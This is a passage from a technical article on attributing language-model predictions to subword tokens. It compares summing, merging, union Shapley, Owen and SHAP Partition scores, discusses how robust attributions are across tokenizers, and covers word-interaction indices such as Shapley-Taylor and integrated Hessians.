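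They also report earlier results on when merging raises a group's value. Derks and Tijs showed that merging never lowers it if every set with a positive dividend lies inside the group or shares at most one player with it. These are the cases $q=0$ and $p=1$ again. Segal showed that merging two players never lowers their value if adding any outside player makes the pair less complementary. Whether merging raises or lowers a two-piece word's score therefore depends on how other words change the joint effect of its pieces, not on how large that effect is. In the original golf example, "_Pal" and "m" have a joint effect only when "Coast" is present, so merging lowers the word's score from 2/3 to 1/2.

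Kępczyński and Skibski (2026), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, object to both summing and merging. In their example, players A and B together produce one unit of a good, and C and D together produce another. Both approaches give a value of 1 to the pair A and B and to the pair A and C, even though removing A and B destroys one unit of output and removing A and C destroys both.

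They propose removing the group's members one at a time, scoring each in the game that is left, and adding the scores. For the Shapley value, the total does not depend on the order of removal. This total is the union Shapley value, which gives a group one player's share of each dividend that involves any of its members, even if it involves several. The pair A and B gets 1/2, and the pair A and C gets 1.

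The table shows the share of a dividend that a word receives under each approach.

| Tokens inside the word ($p$) | Tokens outside ($q$) | Sum: $p/(p+q)$ | Merge: $1/(q+1)$ | Union: $1/(p+q)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/6 |

The union value makes sense for choosing which tokens to delete for the greatest damage, since it doesn't reward picking two tokens from the same combination. It is less suitable as a word score. In the earlier "Himalayas" example, where the two pieces have an effect of 0.6 only together, the word's union value is just 0.3. A word's score would also shrink with every further cut by the tokenizer. (Game theorists have separate indices for the interaction within a group, which a later section covers.)

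Merging a group of pieces defines a new game, so scores from separate calculations need not add up to the total. Suppose two words have two pieces each, and the target is 1 if all four pieces are present and 0 otherwise. Merging each word in a separate calculation, with the other left in pieces, gives it 1/3, so a third of the total is unassigned. Merging both words in the same calculation gives each 1/2 and preserves completeness.

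### The Owen value

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, gives each token its own score, and the scores of a word's tokens add up to the word's score as one unit. Like the Shapley value, it averages over token orders, but only those in which each word's tokens stay together. These orders come from shuffling the words and then shuffling the tokens within each word.

In the original golf example with $k=2$, "_Pal", "m" and "Coast" can be ordered in six ways. Two of them put "Coast" between the pieces, so the Owen value leaves them out. Among the other four, "Coast" comes last twice, and "_Pal" and "m" come last once each. The Owen values are therefore 1/4 for each piece and 1/2 for "Coast". The pieces add up to 1/2, as in the merged case.

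For any target, the Owen values of a word's pieces sum to the Shapley value of the merged word. The pieces are added one after another in a block, so their successive changes sum to the change from adding the whole word at once. The blocks are added in random order, just as merged words would be. Completeness holds for both the pieces and the merged words.

In Fulop's example, two of the three features are interchangeable. The ordinary Shapley values are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and the Owen values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Fulop argues that the Owen values fit the model's workings better, because the interchangeable pair together is just as necessary as the third feature.

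### SHAP's Partition explainer

SHAP, the Python library built around Lundberg and Lee's method, applies this idea to text with its Partition explainer. The explainer works through a tree of features with groups inside groups. Its results are a special case of the Winter value, which extends the Owen value to nested groups by keeping every group in the tree together. SHAP's documentation calls the results Owen values, which Fulop points out isn't quite right because the Owen value has only one level of groups.

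The recursion starts at the top of the tree, with the whole text as one group, and splits each group into two. In the golf example, let the first split separate "Palm" from "Coast":

1. The explainer runs the model with everything hidden, with everything visible, with only "Palm" visible and with only "Coast" visible.
2. The score of "Palm" is the average of its effect without "Coast", which is 0, and its effect with "Coast", which is 1. That gives 1/2.
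3. The explainer then splits "Palm" and measures the effect of "_Pal" with and without "m", each time with and without "Coast". Only one of these four effects is 1, so "_Pal" gets 1/4, and so does "m".

Each group requires four new calculations, because it has two parts and each part has two contexts, so the number of calculations quadruples with every level. A balanced tree over $n$ tokens has $\log_2 n$ levels, so the number of model runs grows with $4^{\log_2 n}=n^2$. For 16 tokens, this is on the order of 256 runs, compared with 65,536 for all combinations.

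The results depend on the tree. If the first split separates "_Pal" from "m Coast", "_Pal" gets 1/2 and the other two tokens get 1/4 each, so "Palm" adds up to 3/4. The piece scores add up to the merged word's score only if the pieces form a group of their own in the tree. Even then, the word's score depends on the groups above it. If a target of 1 requires three one-token words, the Shapley value gives each word 1/3, but a tree that pairs two of them gives those two 1/4 each and the third 1/2.

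Two-way splits also change how a word's score is divided among three pieces. If all three pieces and one other word are necessary, the Owen value gives each piece 1/6, while a tree that joins the first two pieces before adding the third gives them 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4. The word's total is 1/2 either way, so the word score is safer to interpret than the piece scores.

By default, SHAP's text masker, the component that hides tokens, builds the tree for a text. A Chinese-language blog post on versions 0.39 and 0.40, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, describes the procedure. Every token starts as its own group. The masker computes a merge score for each pair of neighbouring groups, joins the pair with the highest score, and repeats this until one group is left. For "What a great movie! if you have no taste.", the masker first forms "what a", "great movie", "if you" and "have no". It later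 adds "taste" to "have no", and eventually joins the part up to the exclamation mark with the rest.

The procedure does not parse grammar. In another blog post, *SHAP源码之Masker*, the default tree for "Hello, world! My name is Yiling He." joins "is" with "Yiling" before it adds "He". It then groups "Hello world" with "My name", which separates the second sentence's subject from its verb. It therefore helps to inspect the tree before adding up piece scores. The documentation lists a parameter for supplying a different tree, but the constructor's signature doesn't include it. In an older copy of SHAP's *_partition.py*, the tree has to come from the masker.

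The same code also limits the number of model runs, to 500 by default, and uses them first on the groups with the largest effects. When the runs are used up, the explainer divides any credit still assigned to a group equally among its tokens. SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook defends this for text, where giving credit to a continuous passage makes sense. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the result as a single score for all tokens in a span.

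In the film example, "great" and "movie" both score 3.89, and the six tokens of "if you have no taste." each score −0.17. By the recursion above, the full tree for this 13-token input takes 494 runs, but the code in the blog post halves the budget and stops after about 248. The explainer never separated "great" from "movie", so a reader might wrongly conclude that the two words are equally positive.

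Splitting a group's credit equally among its tokens brings back the bias towards words with many pieces. If the explainer stops at the group "in Palm Coast" and gives it 0.8, each of its four tokens gets 0.2, so "Palm", which has two tokens, gets 0.4. Raising the budget until the explainer reaches single tokens avoids this.

### Removing words or masking tokens

Some explainers score whole words from the start. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, splits a text into words, deletes random sets of them and runs the model on each altered text. It then fits a linear model that predicts the target from the presence or absence of each word, and the word's coefficient is its score. There are no subword scores to pool, because LIME removes words before the model's tokenizer runs. The drawback is the amount of computation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that LIME uses thousands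 of altered texts by default, regardless of how many units the text has.

Applying LIME to tokens and summing the coefficients would give different results. In a simplified version that deletes each unit with probability ½ and gives all altered texts equal weight, a unit's coefficient is the average target with the unit minus the average without it. If "Palm" is split into $k$ pieces in the original golf example, each piece gets $1/2^k$, so the word's sum is $k/2^k$, which is 1/2 for two pieces, 3/8 for three and 1/4 for four. The merged word always gets 1/2. More pieces lower the summed score here, unlike with the Shapley value, where they raise it.

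SHAP, by contrast, hides individual tokens when it uses a model's own tokenizer. According to its text masker's documentation, it replaces them with the tokenizer's mask token, or with "…" if there is none, and can collapse a run of hidden tokens into a single mask. Hiding only the "m" of "Palm" leaves something like "Pal… Coast", which rarely if ever appears in training text. The masker also outputs a string by default, so the model's tokenizer processes the altered text again and may split the rest of the word into different tokens than in the original.

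Amara and colleagues warn that changing the number or position of tokens can affect an explanation, apart from any change in meaning. Deleting a four-piece word moves all later tokens four places earlier. Replacing each piece with its own mask token avoids this shift.

Explainers that mask tokens can also mask whole words. SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* shows how to build a masker that splits text at `\W`, which matches any character other than a letter, digit or underscore, so "Palm" is one unit and "HER-2/neu" is three. A sentiment example for shapiq, a library for Shapley values and interactions, treats each word as a player and replaces absent words with mask tokens.

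### Gains and costs of merging

Merging the tokens of the "Palm Coast" prompt into its fourteen words reduces the number of versions needed for exact Shapley values from 262,144 to $2^{14}$, or 16,384. Owen values need 81,920 versions if the four extra tokens belong to four different words, because each of these words adds another 16,384 versions in which only one of its two pieces is present.

Merging a word's tokens also avoids running the model on fragments of the word. In the "unhappy" example, two of the four versions contain only half of the word, and one of those has the opposite meaning. The merged score of −2 uses only texts that contain the whole word or none of it. Owen values still require texts with a partly deleted word, but never more than one such word per text.

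The drawback is that a merged score contains no detail about the pieces. It can't show that "happy" alone would raise the target by 2, or which piece of a name had the most effect. Users may want this detail for a prefix, a misspelling or a long compound. Owen values provide it without changing the word score, but they require extra model runs.

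## Does the explanation change when the tokenizer changes?

A different tokenizer can change a word's score even when the text stays the same. If the same model receives the text in another segmentation, any difference comes from the new pieces and the model's response to them. Two models trained with different tokenizers also have different weights, so their explanations may differ because the models rely on different words.

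### One model, another segmentation

A vocabulary usually allows many segmentations of the same text. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count 52 for the word "Tokens" under Llama 2's vocabulary and more than $10^{267}$ for their own abstract. Researchers often sample alternatives with BPE-dropout, which applies byte-pair encoding but skips each merge with a set probability. For example, skipping the last merge in "lower" turns "low" + "er·" into "low" + "e" + "r·".

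Unusual segmentations also occur outside experiments. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) notes that developers sometimes prune or replace a trained model's vocabulary. The model then receives ordinary words in unfamiliar pieces. Even a trivial edit can change how a word is split. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four.

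A word's summed score can change just because the tokenizer splits the word into more pieces. This happened to "Palm" in the golf example, where the model's prediction requires both "Palm" and "Coast".

More pieces also mean a longer baseline. If the baseline replaces every token with a mask token, a text of 18 tokens has a baseline of 18 masks, and splitting one more word makes it 19. The model may give the target a different value on 19 masks than on 18. Let $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ be the text and baseline in the old segmentation, and $x'$ and $\tilde{x}'$ the same in the new one. For scores that satisfy completeness, the total changes by

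$$[f(x')-f(x)]-[f(\tilde{x}')-f(\tilde{x})]$$

Suppose the new segmentation lowers the target's log-probability on the text from −2.0 to −2.1 and raises it on the baseline from −6.0 to −5.5. The total of all scores then falls from 4.0 to 3.4, and 0.5 of that 0.6 drop comes from the baseline.

Integrated gradients also depend on the path from baseline to text. The inputs along this path are blends of embeddings that don't correspond to any text, and each segmentation has its own blends. This is why a word with $k$ pieces scored $k/(k+1)$ in the earlier toy model, with either summing or merging, even though the output didn't depend on $k$.

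Finally, changing the segmentation can change the model's output, and the explanation would then have to change because there is a different prediction to explain. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, gave Llama 2 the word "advanced" in two unusual segmentations. After "_ad" + "vanced", its next-token predictions closely matched those after the normal single token and included "technology". After "_advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word.

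Stable outputs therefore limit the change in only some kinds of score. Suppose that segmenting any text differently, including text with words missing, changed a model's output by at most $\varepsilon$. A score computed by deleting whole words could then change by at most $2\varepsilon$, because it compares two outputs that can each change by $\varepsilon$. This bound holds for leave-one-out on words and for Shapley values with words as players, which average such comparisons. It doesn't cover integrated gradients, which uses gradients at blends of embeddings that don't correspond to text. It also doesn't cover scores computed by deleting single subword pieces, because the fragments left behind depend on the segmentation.

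*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that some attribution methods systematically favour certain positions or punctuation marks, and that the position bias in BERT arises mostly towards the end of the input. Splitting a word shifts every later token by at least one position, so the scores from a position-biased method might change for that reason alone.

### How models assemble words from pieces

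Whether a single piece's score means anything depends partly on what the model does with the piece. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. In each layer, attention moves information between the tokens' hidden states, and a feed-forward network (the MLP) then transforms each one separately. In most current language models, a token can draw only on tokens before it, so the last piece of a word is the earliest place where the model can combine all the pieces.

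When a word is split, the whole word does seem to appear in the hidden state of its last piece. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) cut single-token words into random pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and gave them to Llama 2 with the preceding 100 tokens as context. At each layer, they looked for the vocabulary entry whose embedding best matched the last piece's hidden state. At layer 15, the best match was the original word in more than 80% of cases, and 93.2% of words matched in at least one layer.

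Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own to match, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the hidden state of each word's last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the complete word in 64% of cases, but it did not reproduce 22.6% of the words from any layer.

The last piece matters because it completes the word. A simple classifier distinguished real words from nonwords made of shuffled pieces with 89% accuracy using the last piece's hidden state, but only 61% using the hidden state of the piece before it.

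As a model assembles a word from its pieces, the hidden state at the last piece loses information about those pieces. Feucht and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of Llama 2 and Llama 3 to predict the current token and its neighbours. At the last token of a split word or of a name such as "Star Wars", the classifiers' accuracy for both the current and the preceding tokens fell quickly in the early layers. They call this token erasure and interpret it as a trace of word assembly. Their procedure for using erasure to list the words a model assembles recovered less than 2% of the split words in the test texts. They tested only Llama models and only English text.

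Busigin and Pinter located the step at which Llama 2 combines the pieces of a split word. They paired artificially split words that share a piece, one that the model assembles well and one that it assembles badly. For example, "po" + "or" leads to a late hidden state close to that of the single token "poor", but "err" + "or" does not lead to one close to that of "error". They then copied the output of one component from the "poor" run into the "error" run and measured how far the late hidden state moved towards "poor".

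Copying the attention output at layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) closed 53% of the gap on average, more than any other single component. The same step closed only 6% for ordinary pairs of words such as "the cat" and "a cat", so it is largely specific to assembling words. When a pair shared its first piece, as "folder" and "food" do when cut after "fo", copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap and copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention thus brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one.

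In longer words, the middle pieces pass the information along. Two-piece words closed 80% of the gap by layer 2, while six-piece words took until layer 6. Busigin and Pinter found that the pieces had the same roles in all twelve models they tested.

Their method requires words that also exist as a single token, because it uses that token as the standard of comparison. This excludes names and technical terms that the tokenizer always splits. Piece scores cause the most trouble for these words, and the failures Kaplan and colleagues report suggest that models assemble them less reliably.

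### What word assembly implies for piece scores

The evidence supports giving a word one score, because a word's meaning isn't simply an average of what its pieces contribute separately. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, split each of 500 words in two and tested how well different vectors identified the right word among the 500. Across five models, a vector for the first piece, or the average for both pieces, succeeded at most 66.8% of the time. A vector taken from the model's hidden states after it had processed the whole word succeeded 98.0% to 99.8% of the time.

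An input score measures how the target responds to a change in a token, whatever route the effect takes through the model. Removing "_Pal" disrupts the word that the model would have assembled at "m", so "_Pal" can deserve as high a score as "m". The last piece therefore shouldn't receive the word's entire score, and using only its score would discard the contribution of "_Pal".

Scores for hidden states can differ from scores for the input tokens at the same positions, so nobody should present one as the other. Suppose that from some layer on, the model reads "Palm" only from the position of "m". In the golf example, the Shapley values of the hidden states at that layer are 0 for "_Pal" and 1/2 each for "m" and "Coast", whereas the input tokens have 1/3 each. If the model then assembles the full name at "Coast", as token erasure in names suggests it might, "Coast" gets 1 and the other two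 get 0. Real models are less clear-cut, because earlier positions don't show the same erasure and later tokens can still use information from them.

A piece's score is easiest to interpret when the piece has a meaning of its own. In *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026), Altinok breaks the Turkish word "gelmeyecekti" ("was not going to come") into gel + me + yecek + ti, where "me" expresses the negation. If the tokenizer cuts the word in the same places, the score for "me" can show how much the negation matters. If the whole word is one token, its score can't separate the negation from the rest of the word. Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "_n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which carries part of the word's meaning, so their scores are harder to interpret.

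### How well outputs survive

Language models tuned to follow instructions perform surprisingly well on unfamiliar segmentations of English. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three such models on 20 benchmarks, with no additional training. Qwen-2.5, the most robust of the three, kept 93.4% of its performance when the segmentation was drawn at random from all those finer than the canonical one, and 90.8% when the text was split into single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi ran a similar test on six tasks in 27 languages.

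| Source | Model | Performance kept, random segmentation | Performance kept, single characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Qwen3-8B | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2% | 59.0% |

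The averages hide large differences between tasks. On Winograd problems, which require working out what a pronoun refers to, Qwen-2.5's score fell from 72.4 to 45.8 when the text was split into single characters. Scores were generally lower with finer segmentations than with coarser ones.

Much of the robustness comes from fine-tuning on instructions and responses. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, produced near-nonsense such as "haviin gauests at your hoome" when the prompt was split into single characters. Zheng and colleagues suggest that base models treat the unusual tokens as misspellings and imitate them. Results from testing explanations on an instruction-tuned model may therefore not hold for its base model.

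A new segmentation can also improve the output. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping them from the right raised accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%. The model evidently calculates differently with the new groups, so there is little reason to expect the digits to keep their attribution scores.

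Unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that attributions are unchanged. The probability of the right answer can drop from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the model's answer, and so without changing accuracy. But if the attribution target is the log-probability of that answer, it falls from −0.05 to −0.60, and the attribution scores have to account for the difference. A benchmark average can also stay the same while some answers become wrong and others become right.

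*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) compares OLMo-2's hidden states at the end of programming prompts split into tokens in many ways with those from the canonical segmentation. The average difference shrank during training, without disappearing, in all the layers examined except the final one, where it grew. The paper's final layer differs from the one before it only by a normalization step, so the growth may reflect a change of scale more than a change of content.

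Jain and colleagues found that outputs differed between segmentations even when the model always chose its most likely next token, so the segmentation alone caused the differences. Trying several segmentations solved some mathematics and programming problems that the canonical segmentation did not, though it could make results worse on easy problems. If the same question leads to different programs, an explanation of the model's answer has to specify which segmentation produced it.

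### Differences between languages

Results for English overstate how well models handle a new segmentation. The same Llama 3.1 model kept 87.7% of its performance in English in one study and 76.2% across 27 languages in another. The studies used different tasks and sampled segmentations differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But Ghosh and Jyothi also found differences between languages within their own tests. Languages that the tokenizer normally cuts into more tokens per word were significantly more sensitive to a new segmentation. In Llama, performance dropped a lot for German, French and Portuguese as the pieces became smaller, while English was comparatively stable.

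Similarly, among the English questions of one benchmark, the model was more likely to answer incorrectly after the segmentation changed if the question had more tokens per word. This held even after accounting for whether the model answered correctly with canonical segmentation.

These figures may leave out the worst cases. Ghosh and Jyothi excluded nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, from the main comparison because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters, leaving hardly any finer segmentation to test. In these languages, a piece score often applies to little more than a letter, so users have even more reason to ask for word scores.

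Fine-tuning on varied segmentations makes models less sensitive to how text is split. Ghosh and Jyothi found that fine-tuning this way on English text alone also helped in other languages. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports gains for a small Llama model on two language tasks. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can't stabilise an explanation of the original model.

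### The segmentation of the output

When the target is the log-probability of a given continuation, that continuation can also have several segmentations, but software usually scores only the canonical one. The probability of the text is the sum over all its segmentations, which Geh and colleagues prove is computationally hard to calculate exactly. Their estimates show that the canonical segmentation usually holds nearly all of the probability, so ignoring the others is mostly harmless.

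There are exceptions, even in English. In Google's Gemma, the canonical segmentation of "tongueless" is "_tong" + "uel" + "ess", which has 47.4% of the word's probability, while the more sensible "_tongue" + "less" has 51.8%. For the invented word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical segmentation has only 0.04%, so its log-probability is 7.8 lower than the whole word's. Attribution scores for that segmentation would explain the probability of a token sequence that the model would almost never produce.

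When the target is text that the model generated, it is safer to keep the original tokens than to retokenize the text. Geh and colleagues found that longer generated texts are more likely to contain a non-canonical segmentation, mostly in code and in languages other than English.

### Models trained with different tokenizers

Comparing two ordinary models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3, can't isolate the effect of the tokenizer, because the models also differ in architecture and training data. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained fourteen models of about one billion parameters, each with a different tokenizer but the same architecture, multilingual dataset and training budget. Vocabulary sizes range from 259 entries, for a tokenizer that works on bytes, to more than 256,000. Tokens that occur in several vocabularies start with the same embedding.

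However, the models were trained on different amounts of text. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens, which is roughly 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level tokenizer and 471 gigabytes for Gemma 2's. Altıntaş and colleagues justify this choice by arguing that equal text would require unequal numbers of training steps, and they trained four more models on equal text as a check.

They then tested the models on about 5,000 questions with everyday variations such as typing errors, missing accents and look-alike characters. The byte-level tokenizer and an unconventional one called TokenMonster proved substantially more robust than standard subword tokenizers. The choice of tokenizer therefore changes how a model behaves, so some difference between explanations would be legitimate. The study measured only answers, but its models would be well suited to an attribution experiment.

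A model doesn't necessarily handle a word better if its tokenizer leaves the word whole. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel, 2024) compared the similarity of word vectors from BERT and other models of its generation with a reference measure. Split words often did worse than whole words, but they did better for nouns with several meanings.

Altinok's work on Turkish covers BERT-style models with vocabularies from 2,000 to 128,000 entries and contains some of the few published pictures of attribution across tokenizers. One example uses LIME to explain a judgment about a sentence containing the malformed word "kullanmabilen". The smallest vocabulary splits the word into four pieces and the highlighting spreads over all of them, while the 32,000-entry vocabulary splits it into two and the highlighting looks sharper.

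The sharper picture doesn't show that the explanation is better. If a word has a total score of 0.8, its pieces average 0.2 each when there are four and 0.4 each when there are two, so the colours are stronger with two pieces even though the word matters the same amount. Another set of integrated-gradients heatmaps sums the scores within each word and spreads the sum evenly over its pieces, so it can't show which suffix mattered. These heatmaps also show individual sentences, and the models differ in training data as well as vocabulary, so the heatmaps are illustrations, not a test of the tokenizer's effect.

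### Finer pieces and masking methods

There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble from finer segmentation. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat each model run that LIME or SHAP makes on a masked text as a message that carries a limited amount of information about the explanation. If $k$ of $d$ units matter and all combinations are equally likely, finding the right ones takes

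$$\log_2\binom{d}{k}\ \text{bits}$$

If each run supplies at most $C$ bits, dividing this number by $C$ gives a lower bound on the runs needed for reliable recovery. They prove that when the explanation requires more than $C$ bits per run, the probability of error approaches 1 as the problem grows, whatever the method.

In the "Palm Coast" prompt, suppose that only the two words of the city's name matter. Finding them among the fourteen words takes $\log_2 91$, or 6.5, bits of information. Finding the three tokens that make up the name among eighteen takes $\log_2 816$, or 9.7, bits. If each run gives the same amount of information, finding the tokens takes about 50% more runs than finding the words.

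Each run may also provide less information. The theory assumes that effects roughly add up and treats any deviation as noise. Pieces that work only in combination deviate strongly. Karakaya and Ercetin apply the theory to image regions and leave an empirical test for tokenization to future work. The theory doesn't apply to integrated gradients, which don't use random masks.

### Comparing explanations on shared segments

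Few studies directly measure how much attribution scores change with the tokenizer. Most of the evidence is about outputs or hidden states, which can suggest that the scores change but not by how much. Measuring the change requires units that exist under both tokenizers.

Whole words are the obvious choice, but the definition of a word varies between tokenizers and is unclear in some languages. Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl (2025), in *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, use the shortest segments whose boundaries both tokenizers share. They developed the procedure for fitting a new tokenizer to an existing model, but it works equally well for comparing explanations:

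1. Record where each token starts and ends in the original text, under both tokenizers.
2. Keep only the positions where both tokenizers have a boundary.
3. Treat the text between each shared boundary and the next as one segment.

The paper's example is "formula", which one tokenizer splits into "for", "m" and "ula" and another into "form" and "ula". Keeping only the boundaries that both tokenizers share removes the one after "for" and leaves the segments "form" and "ula".

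Suppose the first tokenizer splits "formula" into "for", "m" and "ula", with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second splits it into "form" and "ula", with scores of 0.3 and 0.1. A token-by-token comparison can't match "for" or "m" to any token from the second tokenizer. If we instead sum the scores within the segments both tokenizations share, the two explanations agree exactly, with 0.3 for "form" and 0.1 for "ula".

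Such a division always exists, though in the worst case the only segment is the entire text. If both tokenizers always cut at spaces, no segment is longer than a word. If one of them has a single token for "New York", the segment has to include both words.

With Shapley values, the sum for a segment still depends on how many tokens the segment is split into. It is therefore better to merge each shared segment into one unit before attribution, so that both calculations use the same units. Deleting the segment from the text, or replacing it with a single mask regardless of its token count, also avoids differences in the number of masks. Any remaining difference between the explanations reflects the models' behaviour and any error in the estimates.

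To judge whether the remaining difference is large, a researcher needs to know how much scores vary when the tokenization stays the same. For one model, the researcher can repeat the calculation on the canonical segmentation with new random samples, then compare that variation with the variation across, say, twenty other segmentations. For two models, rankings or shares of the total are easier to compare than raw scores because the models' outputs may differ in scale. The most useful control is a pair of models with the same tokenizer but different random starting weights. If their explanations differ as much as those of two models with different tokenizers, there is no reason to attribute the difference to the tokenizer.

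## What does a phrase score contain that word scores do not?

A phrase score measures the effect of several words together, so it can be negative even if one of the words has a positive score. The phrase score alone doesn't show whether the words' effects add up or whether the words change each other's effects. To find out, a user needs the interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects.

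### "Not good"

Suppose a sentiment model gives these scores to the four versions of "not good":

| Words present | Sentiment score |
| --- | --- |
| neither | 0 |
| "good" | +2 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| both | −1.5 |

The separate effects add up to +1.5, but the joint effect is −1.5, so the interaction is −3.

The Shapley value divides this interaction equally between the words. "Good" has an effect of +2 when added first and −1 when added after "not", which averages to +0.5. "Not" has an effect of −0.5 when added first and −3.5 when added after "good", which averages to −2. A heatmap would therefore show "good" as mildly positive, even though the phrase is a complaint.

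The phrase score of −1.5 gives the reader one number with the right sign, but in this two-word text it is also the sum of the two Shapley values, so it adds no information that the word scores lack. The interaction does add information. Another model in which "not" always contributes −2 and "good" always contributes +0.5 would have the same Shapley values and phrase score, but its interaction would be zero. Only the interaction distinguishes this model, which just treats "not" as a negative word, from the first, which reverses the meaning of "good" after "not".

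Interactions are useful for finding faults in a model. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) argues that a sentiment model needs fixing if it has no detectable interaction between a negation and the word it modifies.

An interaction is a poor substitute for the phrase score, though, because its sign can be misleading. If "bad" and "awful" score −2 each alone and the two together score −3, their interaction is +1. The second word lowers the score by less than the first, but the phrase is still strongly negative. A reader who sees only the +1 might think that the phrase has a positive score.

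### The Shapley interaction index

In a longer text, the interaction of two words depends on which other words are present. "Not" reverses "good" in "not good" but not in "not only good". For words $i$ and $j$, and a set $T$ of other words that are present, the interaction is

$$\Delta_{ij}(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of this difference over all possible sets $T$. With $t$ for the number of words in $T$ and $n$ for the number in the text,

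$$I_{ij}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{t!\,(n-t-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(T)$$

The weights come from random orderings of the players, as they do for the Shapley value, with the pair treated as one player. The index is the average of $\Delta_{ij}$ over these orderings, measured each time with only the words that come before the pair present. In "not only good", "only" comes before the pair "not" and "good" in half of the orderings. If the interaction is −3 without "only" and 0 with it, the index is −1.5. A similar formula covers groups of three or more words.

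Like the exact Shapley value, the exact index requires running the model on all $2^n$ versions of the text, but the same runs can be used for every pair. Sampling reduces the computation, but it can still take a long time. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) estimated in *Explaining Explanations* that computing all pairs for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each would take about 1,000 hours, even with only 200 samples and a small network.

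The index supplements the Shapley values, but the two don't sum to the total effect. In "not good", the Shapley values already include the interaction, so adding the −3 again gives −4.5 instead of −1.5. *Faith-Shap* (2022) calls this lack of completeness a critical caveat. Dhamdhere and colleagues report that the index can exaggerate interactions or give them seemingly wrong signs.

Their alternative, the Shapley-Taylor index, satisfies completeness. When it scores words and pairs, each word gets only the effect it has alone, and the pairs share everything else. In "not good", "not" gets −0.5, "good" gets +2 and the pair gets −3, which add up to −1.5. The pair's score is the average of $\Delta_{ij}$ over random orders of all the words. In each order, $\Delta_{ij}$ is measured with only the words that precede both members of the pair as context. An exact calculation again takes $2^n$ runs.

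### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues derive interactions by applying integrated gradients to themselves. A word's integrated-gradients score is a function of the whole input, so one can ask how much each other word contributes to that score. For two input numbers $x_i$ and $x_j$, the answer is

$$\Gamma_{ij}=(x_i-\tilde{x}_i)(x_j-\tilde{x}_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(\tilde{x}+\alpha\beta(x-\tilde{x})\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

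The second derivative measures how fast the slope for one number changes as the other changes. A Hessian is the table of all these derivatives. Like integrated gradients, the method averages along the straight path from baseline to input, but here it averages these derivatives.

Each token's embedding contains many numbers, so the interaction score for two tokens is the sum of the scores for all pairs of numbers, one from each token. In the same way, summing the scores for all pairs of pieces from two words gives the same result as merging each word's pieces before scoring. Interactions among a word's own pieces become part of that word's main effect, which is what remains of its score after subtracting its interactions with other words.

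In "not good", let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when "not" and "good" are present and 0 when they are absent. The function $-0.5a+2b-3ab$ matches all four sentiment scores. Its mixed second derivative is −3 everywhere, and $\alpha\beta$ averages ¼, so $\Gamma$ is −0.75. This is the effect of "not" on the score of "good" and also the reverse, so the pair's total is −1.5. The main effects are −1.25 for "not" and +1.25 for "good". The main effects and the pair's total sum to −1.5, as completeness requires, but the main effects include half of the interaction of −3.

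It is therefore worth checking which version of the pair score a paper uses. Janizek and colleagues define $\Gamma_{ij}$ for one direction, whereas *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) adds both directions, which doubles the score.

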